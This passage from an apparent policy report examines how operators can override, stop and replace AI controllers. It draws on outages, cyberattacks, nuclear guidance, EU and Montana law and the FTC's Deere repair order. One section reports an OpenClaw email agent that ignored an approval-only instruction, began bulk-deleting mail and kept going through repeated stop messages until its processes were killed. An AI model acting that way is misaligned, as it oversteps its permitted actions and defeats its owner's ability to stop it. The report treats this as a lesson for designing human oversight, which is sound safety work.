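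Later that morning the engineers made a simpler override. Automatic health checks were removing working equipment from service because new servers did not yet have their network settings. The engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., once the servers had recovered. This worked because they could disable one automatic function and leave the rest of the service running.

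Customers had fewer options. For about an hour and a half, many could not sign in to the console they use to manage their systems, and for nearly three hours they could not open a support case. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account data was sending it invalid responses, so the site turned away legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to keep working if that system did not respond, but had not designed it to handle invalid responses. An operator running an AI controller on AWS could therefore have lost the controller, the console and access to AWS support at the same time.

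### An AI agent that kept working after stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, could not use her phone to stop an AI agent running on her computer. She was running the agent with OpenClaw, software that takes instructions through messaging apps. The main evidence is her posts and screenshots, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

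Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. She said the agent lost her instruction at that point. It then began running commands to delete old emails in bulk.

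At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. According to Willison's description of the screenshots, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent continued. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". She also wrote that it had been deleting her emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to. The extent of the damage is therefore unclear, but the accounts agree that her messages did not stop the agent.

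Those messages went through the software she was trying to stop, so they could work only if it treated them as commands. OpenClaw's developers seem to have seen the problem the same way. According to the release notes, test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes do not mention Yue, but both phrases match what she typed. Their examples do not include her other message, "Stop don't do anything".

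A longer list of stop phrases makes a stop message more likely to work, but the message still depends on the agent's software. Yue avoided that dependence by ending the processes through the operating system, though she had to be at the computer to do it. In principle, an owner in her position could also use a phone to withdraw the agent's permission to use the email account. This would work through the email provider, which the agent does not control. An owner who has never looked for that setting would probably not find it within three minutes, so someone should test it before connecting the agent.

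### How much a shared cause adds to the risk

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail for the same reason. A simple formula shows how much such failures weaken an override. Suppose the AI controller and the override each have a probability *p* of failing in a given month, and a share *β* of those failures comes from causes that disable both, such as a lost network connection.

Both fail from a shared cause with probability *βp*. Each also fails from its own causes with probability (1 − *β*)*p*, and these separate failures coincide with probability (1 − *β*)²*p*². The chance of losing both is therefore about

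(1 − *β*)²*p*² + *βp*.

With *p* = 0.01, or a 1 per cent chance of failure for each, the results are:

| Share of failures that hit both (*β*) | Chance of losing both | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 1 in 925 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the operator is about eleven times as likely to lose both the controller and the override as if they failed independently. With *β* still at 0.1, each would have to become ten times as reliable (*p* = 0.001) to bring the joint risk back to about 0.0001. Equipment that much better is expensive, and moving the override to its own power supply and wiring may cost much less.

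An independent override does not help much if it is unreliable. Suppose the water works has a fully separate manual switch that nobody has tried for years, and it fails one time in five. If the controller has a 0.01 chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. That is nearly twice the risk with a well-maintained override that shares a tenth of its failures with the controller.

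*β* is hard to estimate. Two copies of the same program given the same bad reading will usually make the same mistake, so for that fault *β* is close to 1. A second AI model that checks the first may share its training data, its cloud provider or the sensor that misled it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that the number of safeguards is less informative than what each depends on. An operator can start by listing what the override needs, such as electricity, a network, a log-in service, a sensor and a person with the password, and marking each item the AI system also needs.

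### Manual controls in nuclear control rooms

US nuclear regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and their guidance is unusually specific about what an independent override requires. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) sets out how agency staff should review digital systems that control or protect a reactor. It addresses hidden design defects, which testing may miss and which can disable several copies of a system together. The agency says traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are, so it asks whether the plant could cope if one happened.

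The NRC's policy requires applicants to provide displays and manual controls in the main control room that are "independent and diverse" from the digital system, where "diverse" means unlikely to fail from the same cause. These displays and controls must let operators carry out the functions that prevent an immediate threat to the public, such as shutting down the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and sealing the containment building.

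The criteria cover all four parts of override knowledge:

- **Diagnostics:** The displays show operators what they need to monitor and control these functions, and the fault that disables the digital system does not affect them.
- **Tooling:** The manual controls connect downstream of any equipment the fault could disable, so their signals do not have to pass through it.
- **Documentation:** The plant has approved procedures for the manual actions.
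- **Practice:** Operators receive appropriate training, and the applicant shows that the actions are both feasible and reliable.

At the water works, a stop control downstream of the AI controller would be a switch wired directly to the pumps' speed drives. The password-protected "manual" button doesn't qualify, because its signal passes through the controller's software. The old float gauge would provide an independent water-level reading if it has its own wiring and does not share the electronic sensor's faults. The operator would also need an independent pressure gauge at the pump inlet to tell a stuck sensor from a shortage of water.

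The requirement is flexible. The document is guidance for NRC staff, not a regulation, and the controls need not be hardwired or built to the highest safety grade. Applicants may propose another approach if the plant's design is as safe overall, but they must justify any criteria they do not meet. This flexibility is reasonable, since a reactor that cools itself without pumps may need fewer manual controls. But it requires the NRC to judge each design, and few other industries have a regulator with the staff to do that.

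Independent controls also create a risk, because operators can misuse them, as they did at Three Mile Island. The NRC asks for independent displays, which help limit this risk.

### Working by hand after two cyberattacks

Stopping a faulty system leaves its work undone. Two well-known cyberattacks forced organisations to keep working without their computers at very short notice. Neither attack involved a faulty AI controller, but the staff faced the same problem as an operator who has just switched one off.

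On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of the systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. According to an analysis for the US electricity industry (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016), the attackers then overwrote the software in devices that linked the control centres to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. They also hindered the recovery by wiping computers and flooding a call centre with telephone calls. The distributors sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand.

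On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, encrypting files so that the attackers could demand payment. The company refused to pay and switched many plants to manual operation, but some production lines had to stop. The BBC reported that staff worked with pen and paper and that retired workers returned to help run production lines the old way.

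| | Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | Norsk Hydro, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by hand | Closing breakers at substations | Running production lines and handling orders |
| People | Crews who travelled to each site | Plant staff, helped by retired workers |
| Time | Power back within about six hours; control centres still impaired two months later | Most of the extrusion business at 70 to 80 per cent of normal output after a week |
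| Cost | About 225,000 customers lost power | 550 to 650 million kroner in the first half of 2019, by the company's estimate |

The Ukrainian distributors restored power quickly because each breaker could be closed on site and the crews knew how to do it. They could deliver electricity without the control centre, but they had to keep people available to operate equipment that one person could normally control from a desk. An organisation can keep this up for weeks only if it has enough staff.

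Norsk Hydro had a harder task, because workers who could run an aluminium press by hand still had to know what customers had ordered, and that information was on the computers the company had lost. An operator preparing for an AI failure should therefore keep copies of current orders, settings and contact details as well as the manual, and store them where the same failure cannot affect them.

Both organisations also benefited from older ways of working. The substations still had equipment that people could operate by hand, and Norsk Hydro could call on people who remembered how the work was done before the computers. A plant designed around an AI controller may have neither. Its owner would have to pay for manual controls that seem unnecessary in normal operation, and for training people who have never done the work without the AI.

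### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Organisations often name staff as their fallback without checking whether those people could do the work. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control". For him, a human fallback counts only if the organisation has enough people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay ready. He calls a fallback that fails this test "fictional". Shelby wrote for British financial firms, but the test applies just as well to a hospital or a water company.

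He sorts AI systems into three classes by what would happen without them:

- **Substitutable:** The organisation could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- **Degradable:** A manual process or a simpler program could keep a reduced service running.
- **Irreducible:** Nothing else can do the job, so the service stops when the AI does.

An organisation can turn a degradable system into an irreducible one without changing the AI. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces a set of fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The old rules remain a fallback only if the bank keeps them up to date instead of discarding them. In another example, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customer questions and keeps a staffed contact centre as a backup. The main danger is that the firm will cut the staff to save money.

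Suppose the firm receives 6,000 questions a day. The AI answers 4,500, and 25 employees answer the other 1,500, or 60 each. During an outage, the firm would need 100 employees to answer everything, but only 1,200 of the questions are urgent. The 25 employees can answer those and leave the rest until later, so the firm has a workable fallback.

A year later the AI answers 5,100 questions a day, and the firm needs only 15 employees for the remaining 900. Customers notice no difference, but in an outage those 15 would leave 300 urgent questions unanswered a day. The firm's plan may still name the contact centre as its fallback, and nobody would find this shortfall by reading the plan.

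The firm also has to decide in advance when to switch, so that each operator doesn't have to make that judgment alone. Firms usually set a limit on how long a service may be unavailable, but an AI system can go on answering promptly while its answers get worse. Shelby therefore recommends setting a second limit, for correctness, and running test cases regularly to show when the system has crossed it. A water company might switch to manual control if the AI's level reading differs from the float gauge by more than 10 per cent for five minutes.

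Shelby's argument is persuasive, but he supports it with hypothetical examples rather than data on firms that did or did not rehearse. He also accepts that a model accessed through a vendor's service is much harder for a firm to monitor, since the vendor may change the version without notice. For irreducible systems, he recommends planning an exit and, where possible, building software so that the firm can replace the model. This makes it easier to change vendors, but the replacement still needs testing, and two models hosted by the same cloud company could fail together.

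### When stopping costs too much

An operator may have a working stop control and still not use it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the technical means to stop an AI system while stopping it becomes harder in practice. If a hospital or a payment network depends on the system, stopping it causes immediate, certain disruption, while the harm from letting it run may be uncertain and come later. Operators face this trade-off even when the law requires a stop button.

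The decision can be put in a simple form. Let *q* be the probability that the AI system is about to cause serious harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *S* the cost of stopping. If stopping would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile on average when

*q* > *S* ÷ *H*.

Suppose a fault at the water works would cause $200,000 of damage. Without a fallback, stopping the controller would interrupt the supply and cost $40,000, so the operator should stop it only if she thinks a fault is at least 20 per cent likely. If she can run the pumps by hand for an extra $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent, so she can act on a suspicion and investigate afterwards.

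A cheap fallback therefore makes up for some missing diagnostics. An operator without access to the vendor's logs may never become sure enough to justify a $40,000 stop, but she can often justify one that costs $1,000. The logs are still valuable, because without them she may repeatedly stop a controller that is working properly and come to treat each warning as a nuisance. Manual operation can also introduce errors, and *S* should include that risk.

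The operator may not weigh these costs as her employer or the public would. If she gets the blame for every unnecessary stop but not for harm caused by the AI, she will wait too long to stop the system. An employer can reduce this pressure by writing down the conditions for a stop and promising not to discipline anyone who follows them.

Stopping only part of a system can also reduce disruption, whereas a single button that turns off everything leaves the operator with only the most disruptive option. AWS's engineers switched off one automatic function and left the rest of the service running. After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, although it describes such automation as crucial to keeping hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. An AI pump controller might likewise have a setting that lets it keep recommending speeds but not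 change them.

However, stopping one component does not always stop the process. Sienicki and Sienicki note that other copies of an AI system may continue, and that people or programs may already have acted on its output. If the water works' controller sends its forecasts to a second program that orders treatment chemicals, turning off the controller will not cancel an order based on a false reading. The stop procedure has to list such connections.

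### Drills that test the whole override

Facebook's engineers had practised part of their recovery before the 2021 outage through "storm" drills, in which they deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. When they restored the backbone, they knew that switching everything on at once could cause new crashes and strain the electrical systems, since power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Facebook credits the drills with helping them bring services back gradually without another major failure. But it had never simulated losing the entire backbone, so the drills had not shown that the repair tools would fail too.

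A good drill therefore takes away the things an operator is likely to lose together. At the water works, it might go like this:

1. On a quiet day, with the tank full and a second operator standing by, a supervisor disconnects both the AI controller and the plant's internet connection.
2. The operator on shift uses only the independent gauges, the direct pump switch and a printed procedure. She may not telephone the vendor.
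3. The supervisor times how long she takes to notice, diagnose and act, and compares the total with the 20 minutes available.
4. The plant stays on manual control through at least one change of shift, to test whether the next operator can take over.
5. The operators check the AI's readings against their own, reconnect it and watch its first decisions before they give it back full control.

Later drills can be held at night or include a false sensor reading. The last step matters because restarting can cause a second failure, as happened at AWS when its servers all tried to reconnect.

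A small plant cannot prove by drills alone that its override is reliable. If it runs one drill a month for a year and all 12 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 successful drills in a row, or 25 years. Drills are much better at finding particular faults, such as a dead battery, a changed password or a page missing from the procedure. The plant can fix each of these the same day. It should then repeat the drill, because the first fault may have stopped the operator from reaching another.

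## What current rules require of AI vendors and operators

After a failed drill, the water company can replace a dead battery or a missing page itself, but it needs the vendor to supply the log or the password behind the "manual" button. As of December 2026, few laws require vendors to provide either. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and calls the vendor of an AI system its "provider". Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, and those duties do not apply yet.

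### When the EU's high-risk rules apply

An AI system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or serving as a safety component in the water supply. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May to postpone them. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the European Parliament endorsed the change on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital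 Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume it meets the matching legal requirement. In May 2023, the European Commission requested these standards from Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note it keeps up to date. So vendors still have no harmonised standard for logs or stop controls.

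Many systems will remain exempt after the rules take effect. If a vendor sold a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union explains that one early sale also exempts later units of the same model. A private water company could therefore buy a pump controller in 2031 that is exempt from the high-risk rules because the vendor sold the first one in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities, even those sold before the relevant date, must comply by 2 August 2030.

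The supplier of a controller that uses a hosted model has to replace the model when its developer retires it, and the Omnibus does not settle whether that counts as a significant change. If it does, the controller would soon lose this exemption, while one that runs a fixed model could keep it for years.

The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The pump controller would probably still qualify, even if its vendor described it as a way to save electricity, because its failure could cut off a hospital's water.

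### Logs, instructions and stop controls

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces the purposes these logs must serve, including helping the operator monitor the system. The Act does not specify who holds the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep them for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the log is on the vendor's server, the water company has no log to keep, and neither article expressly entitles it to a copy. The company's best argument for access would be that the Act requires it to monitor the controller, which it cannot do without seeing the log.

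Even a complete system log may not explain why an override failed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture breakdowns in how people delegate and oversee work. At the water works, a log might show the speed the controller set but not that two operators each thought the other was watching the tank.

Vendors must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The list of contents in the European Commission's *Article 13* includes:

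- the accuracy an operator can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or create risks;
- the measures for human oversight, including any that help operators interpret the output;
- maintenance, including software updates and how often they are needed;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

A manual for last year's software would probably fail the requirement to be correct. But the list of what instructions for use must contain does not mention schematics, repair procedures or service passwords. It also covers only known or foreseeable problems, and nobody knows all the ways a learned model can fail.

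Article 14, reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), deals directly with override. It requires the vendor to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or "similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. These abilities correspond to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

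Article 14 clearly covers rejecting an output and stopping the system. The stop must be safe, so a button that cut power to the pumps at the water works would not meet the requirement. The right to intervene may include taking over by hand, but the article does not specifically require manual controls or a stop that works independently of the AI's software. It does not mention repair or lasting reconfiguration.

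The password-locked button seems to breach Article 14, because the person on shift cannot use it. The vendor could argue that overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that calling its technicians is a procedure similar to pressing a button. That argument is weak when harm comes in 20 minutes, but the article sets no time limit, so a regulator or court would have to decide.

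### Who receives the technical documents

Besides instructions, vendors of high-risk systems must write technical documentation showing how the system meets the Act's requirements, but this is for regulators and the bodies that assess products, not for operators. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, can also order access to certain AI systems and explanations of them. A regulator may therefore obtain an explanation that the system's operator cannot.

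Article 25 requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's vendor on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The maker of the pump controller could use this rule to obtain test access from the model's developer. The water company is not a party to that agreement, so it benefits only if the maker passes the information on.

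An operator can gain similar rights by becoming a provider, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system. The original vendor must then give the operator technical documentation, the known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Trade secrets keep their legal protection, according to the copy of the Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

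This is the closest the Act comes to requiring access for operators, but an operator that gets access this way becomes the new provider and takes on the vendor's duties, including assessing whether the modified system complies. A water company that changes a pressure limit as the instructions allow would remain an operator, while one that retrained the controller might become its provider. The FDA draws a similar line between servicing a medical device and remanufacturing it.

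Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which include large language models, and has applied since August 2025. Their developers must give companies that build the models into AI systems enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. A water company could ask for these documents if it built its own controller on a hosted model, but not if it bought a finished controller. The article does not oblige developers to reveal a model's reasoning text or keep old versions available, so it does not prevent the problems that customers of hosted models face when they debug a system or when a model version is retired.

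### What operators have to do themselves

Operators of high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the regulator. The Act does not require the operator to have a fallback, so a water company could be legally required to switch off a controller even if it has no other way to run the pumps.

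The Act also sets no minimum amount of practice, unlike the US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies assume an organisational chart is enough to document human oversight. The chart shows who has authority over the controller but not whether that person could run the pumps.

One training duty already applies to all operators, whether or not their systems are high-risk. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Union justified the change by saying that the old duty burdened smaller companies. The practical loss may be small, because a course on how AI works does not teach staff to run pumps by hand.

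Many AI agents fall outside the high-risk rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that an agent is high-risk only if its use or product falls into one of the Act's categories. An agent that sorts email normally would not, so Article 14 would not require its developer to provide a working stop control. Gardhouse et al. also argue that the Act was written for fairly stable systems and clear roles, while agents change their behaviour as they work and widen the information gaps between model developers, system vendors and operators.

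### Machines and the data they produce

The Omnibus took AI in factory robots and other industrial machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. It requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as relocating the protection, not dropping it. That is largely true for vendors, because the Commission must reflect the AI Act's rules on logs, instructions and human oversight. But it does not have to reflect Article 26, which requires operators to assign trained overseers and suspend use of a risky system. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

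The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 to machines with or without AI. Manufacturers must supply instructions that cover maintenance and what to do in a breakdown. They may publish these online, but users must be able to download and print them so they have them when the machine fails. The manufacturer must keep them online for the machine's expected lifetime or ten years, whichever is longer. Most machines also need an emergency stop. If a machine's safety software learns and changes in use, the manufacturer must ensure that the software's safety-related decisions are recorded and that each record is kept for a year. The records are for regulators checking compliance, so this rule gives operators no right to them for diagnosing faults.

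Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled people and companies that own, rent or lease a connected product to the data it generates, free of charge and, where feasible, in real time. They can also have the data sent to a repairer of their choice. At the water works, this diagnostic data should include the level and pressure sensor readings and the information needed to interpret them.

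The right does not cover what a vendor's proprietary software infers from the data. The operator might therefore get the reading of "full" but not an explanation of why the controller slowed the pumps. In this case the reading could be enough, because she can compare it with the float gauge. Manufacturers may insist on confidentiality to protect trade secrets and can refuse requests in exceptional cases. The Data Act also covers only reading data, so it does not entitle anyone to the password needed to change a setting.

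### Guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies published much more specific advice for operators of industrial plants. To counter the loss of manual skills, the agencies suggest training teams to check the AI against other evidence, such as temperature sensors, vibration or their own senses.

Several of the recommendations would reduce an operator's dependence on the vendor:

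- The contract should say when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over this.
- Buyers should ask whether the product can run on site or without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud.
- The vendor should tell customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- Every process that uses AI should have a way to revert to manual control or older automation, with thresholds for when to do so.

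A contract on these terms would solve most of the problems at the water works. The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. A water company that followed this advice would not let a hosted language model set pump speeds where an error could endanger people.

All of this advice is voluntary, but a contract can make it legally binding. A small utility buying one controller has little power to make a vendor agree to such terms. Several utilities could ask for the same terms together, which a vendor would find harder to refuse.

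### Montana's abandoned shutdown rule

Montana's legislature considered making a shutdown capability compulsory for critical infrastructure under AI control. *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), which was mainly meant to limit government restrictions on computing, would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Operators would also have had to test a fallback plan for running without the AI and review it every year.

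Montana legislators removed the shutdown requirement from the bill before the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes the law as part of a wider retreat from AI regulation in US states, which it attributes to competition with China and a change in federal policy.

The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires operators only to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and it states no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the operator doesn't have to follow it. That framework recommends having ways to deactivate AI systems that misbehave, so a careful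 operator would probably plan for this.

The original bill had a weakness too, because it put the whole duty on operators. A water company would have needed a way to disable its controller but would have gained no right to the vendor's password. The company would still have had a strong reason to reject any controller it could not disable, so vendors that wanted to sell to Montana's utilities would have had to respond. The bill also left "reasonable" undefined, although a few minutes might be reasonable for a pump and several hours for a system that schedules maintenance.

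### Do duties to oversee AI reduce risk?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, so the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and blame front-line staff for the results. Green would require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

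The objection fits the water works well. If a rule put the operator in charge of the controller but left the log and the password with the vendor, the plant would only look safer, and the operator would be the obvious person to blame.

Defenders of the AI Act can point out that vendors must also meet its requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and that human oversight under Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. Much of Green's evidence also concerns officials judging predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which they cannot check at the time. A plant operator with an independent gauge can often find out within minutes whether the AI is wrong. Oversight can therefore work under good conditions, but Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable because a vendor or operator may wrongly assume that those conditions exist.

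Collecting evidence of compliance is difficult. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to do it. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been trained. This takes few resources, but a password-locked button might pass. Alternatively, researchers can run a trial in which overseers monitor the AI for a set period, and record whether they notice and correct bad outputs. Trials give much better evidence, but they need specialist staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest using a trial where a checklist leaves doubt, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

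An operator's access to logs and controls is easier to test than her attention or judgement. An inspector could disconnect the vendor's server, ask the operator on shift to open the log and take over the pumps, and time her. The locked button would fail this test immediately. The test would identify cases where oversight is impossible from the start, but it cannot replace a trial because it would not show whether she would notice a fault on an ordinary night.

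### How the rules compare

Governments may yet agree on something broader. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal is not binding. The water-works operator already has the authority to overrule her controller, so a general commitment to human control would do little for her unless countries followed it with laws on what vendors must hand over.

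None of the instruments in the table requires vendors to give operators the same repair tools that the vendors' own technicians use. Deere agreed to do this in its settlement with the FTC.

| Instrument | Documentation | Diagnostics | Tooling | Practice | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Instructions for use | Automatic logs, but no express right to a copy | Means to override and stop | Competent, trained overseers; no minimum practice | Not yet: from December 2027 or August 2028 |
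| EU AI Act, Article 4 | None | None | None | Support for AI literacy | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Model documents, for companies that build on the model | None | None | None | Yes |
| EU Data Act | Information needed to interpret the data | Data from connected products | None | None | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Instructions, including for maintenance and breakdowns | Some safety records, for regulators only | Emergency stop on most machines | Training instructions where necessary | Not yet: from January 2027 |
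| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Operating procedures; details of AI features | Logged inputs and outputs; alternative sensors | Operator control over disabling AI; reversion to manual control | Training to keep manual skills | No |
| Montana SB 212, as introduced | Fallback plan | None | Capability to disable the AI | Testing and yearly review of the plan | No: never enacted in this form |
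| Montana SB 212, as enacted | Risk management policy | None | None | None | Yes |

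## How an access mandate for AI-controlled systems could be written

The best available model for an AI access mandate is the settlement that the FTC, five states and Deere filed with the court on 8 July 2026. The FTC's 30-page *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) sets out what Deere must give the people who run its machines. Deere's earlier promises had produced little access, and most of the order's clauses block a specific way of formally keeping such a promise without providing useful access.

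### What each clause of the Deere order prevents

The central clause requires Deere to offer every owner and independent repair shop in the United States repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have. This rules out the arrangement Deere began in 2017, in which customers could buy only a weaker product than dealers had.

Deere could still dispute what "equivalent" means, so the order lists 27 functions. They include reading and clearing fault codes, calibrating equipment, replacing and reprogramming ECUs, and searching the database of known solutions. Three others matter most when a machine refuses to run:

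- Owners can disable and reset electronic locks and immobilisers when a repair requires it.
- They can carry out an "emissions inducement override". An engine may limit its own power or shut down when its pollution controls report a fault, and this function returns it to full operation during or after a repair.
- They can diagnose and reprogram offline, so a field with no mobile signal does not prevent a repair.

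Because any list goes out of date, Deere must also provide anything else a machine needs to work fully to factory specifications. The industry's 2018 promise of tools for "basic" repairs did not include this standard.

Deere must offer all this on "fair and reasonable terms". Seven factors determine whether a price qualifies: what dealers pay for similar items after discounts, what the item costs Deere to provide, what other manufacturers charge, what owners and repair shops can afford, how Deere distributes it, how much people use it, and inflation. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026) explains that the affordability factor should stop Deere from making tools technically available at prices few farmers can pay. But the factors have no weights, and there is no maximum price. If other manufacturers also charge a lot, the comparison with them could even help Deere justify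 a high price.

A manufacturer could comply at first and then put every improvement into a new dealer-only product. Deere must therefore release upgrades and new repair tools to owners once more than 50 per cent of its US dealer locations have them. FTC chair Ferguson reasons that a tool in so many locations is past the pilot stage and probably affects competition. If Deere passes that threshold with a tool it does not plan to share, it has 10 days to tell the FTC and the states why.

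Because dealers profit from repairs, Deere has to instruct them to promote the tools and sell them to anyone who asks, and not to retaliate in sales, financing or servicing against owners who use them. Deere only has to give the instruction, which is a weakness. Dealers did not sign the order, and they keep their "reasonable business judgment" about matters such as a customer's location or credit. Deere must also write to everyone who bought equipment, parts or service in the previous three years, which may raise the low use of PRO Service.

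Deere must submit its first compliance report 30 days after the judge signs the order. It must then report every 60 days until it has released all the functions, and once a year for ten years. Deere has to list complaints about access or retaliation, give the price of every licence and explain how it set its prices. Officials can inspect its records on five days' notice.

The enforcement terms are unusually strong. To hold a company in civil contempt, a US court normally needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it broke an unambiguous order. Deere has accepted a lower standard, under which the FTC or a state must show that a violation is more likely than not. Deere has also given up the defence that a clause was ambiguous, provided the clause is specific and reasonably detailed. The order lasts ten years. For four years after that, the FTC and the states can present evidence of an earlier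 violation and ask for at least four more years of duties. The order gives farmers no right to enforce it themselves.

By contrast, Deere's earlier memorandums had few or no enforcement mechanisms, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. In the same article, Nathan Proctor of PIRG calls the order "much better" than the farmers' class settlement. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the FTC's current leaders have urged "substantial caution" about remedies that regulate a company's conduct, because they can be hard to monitor. The reports and inspections make monitoring easier, but only if officials keep using them for ten years. There may be political support for that. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* notes that the FTC began the case under a Democratic majority and settled it under a Republican one.

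Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that the settlement raised questions about why the government did not go to trial. The settlement binds only Deere, but a judgment might have decided whether it is illegal to withhold repair tools in this way, which would have mattered to other manufacturers.

### The engine supplier's veto

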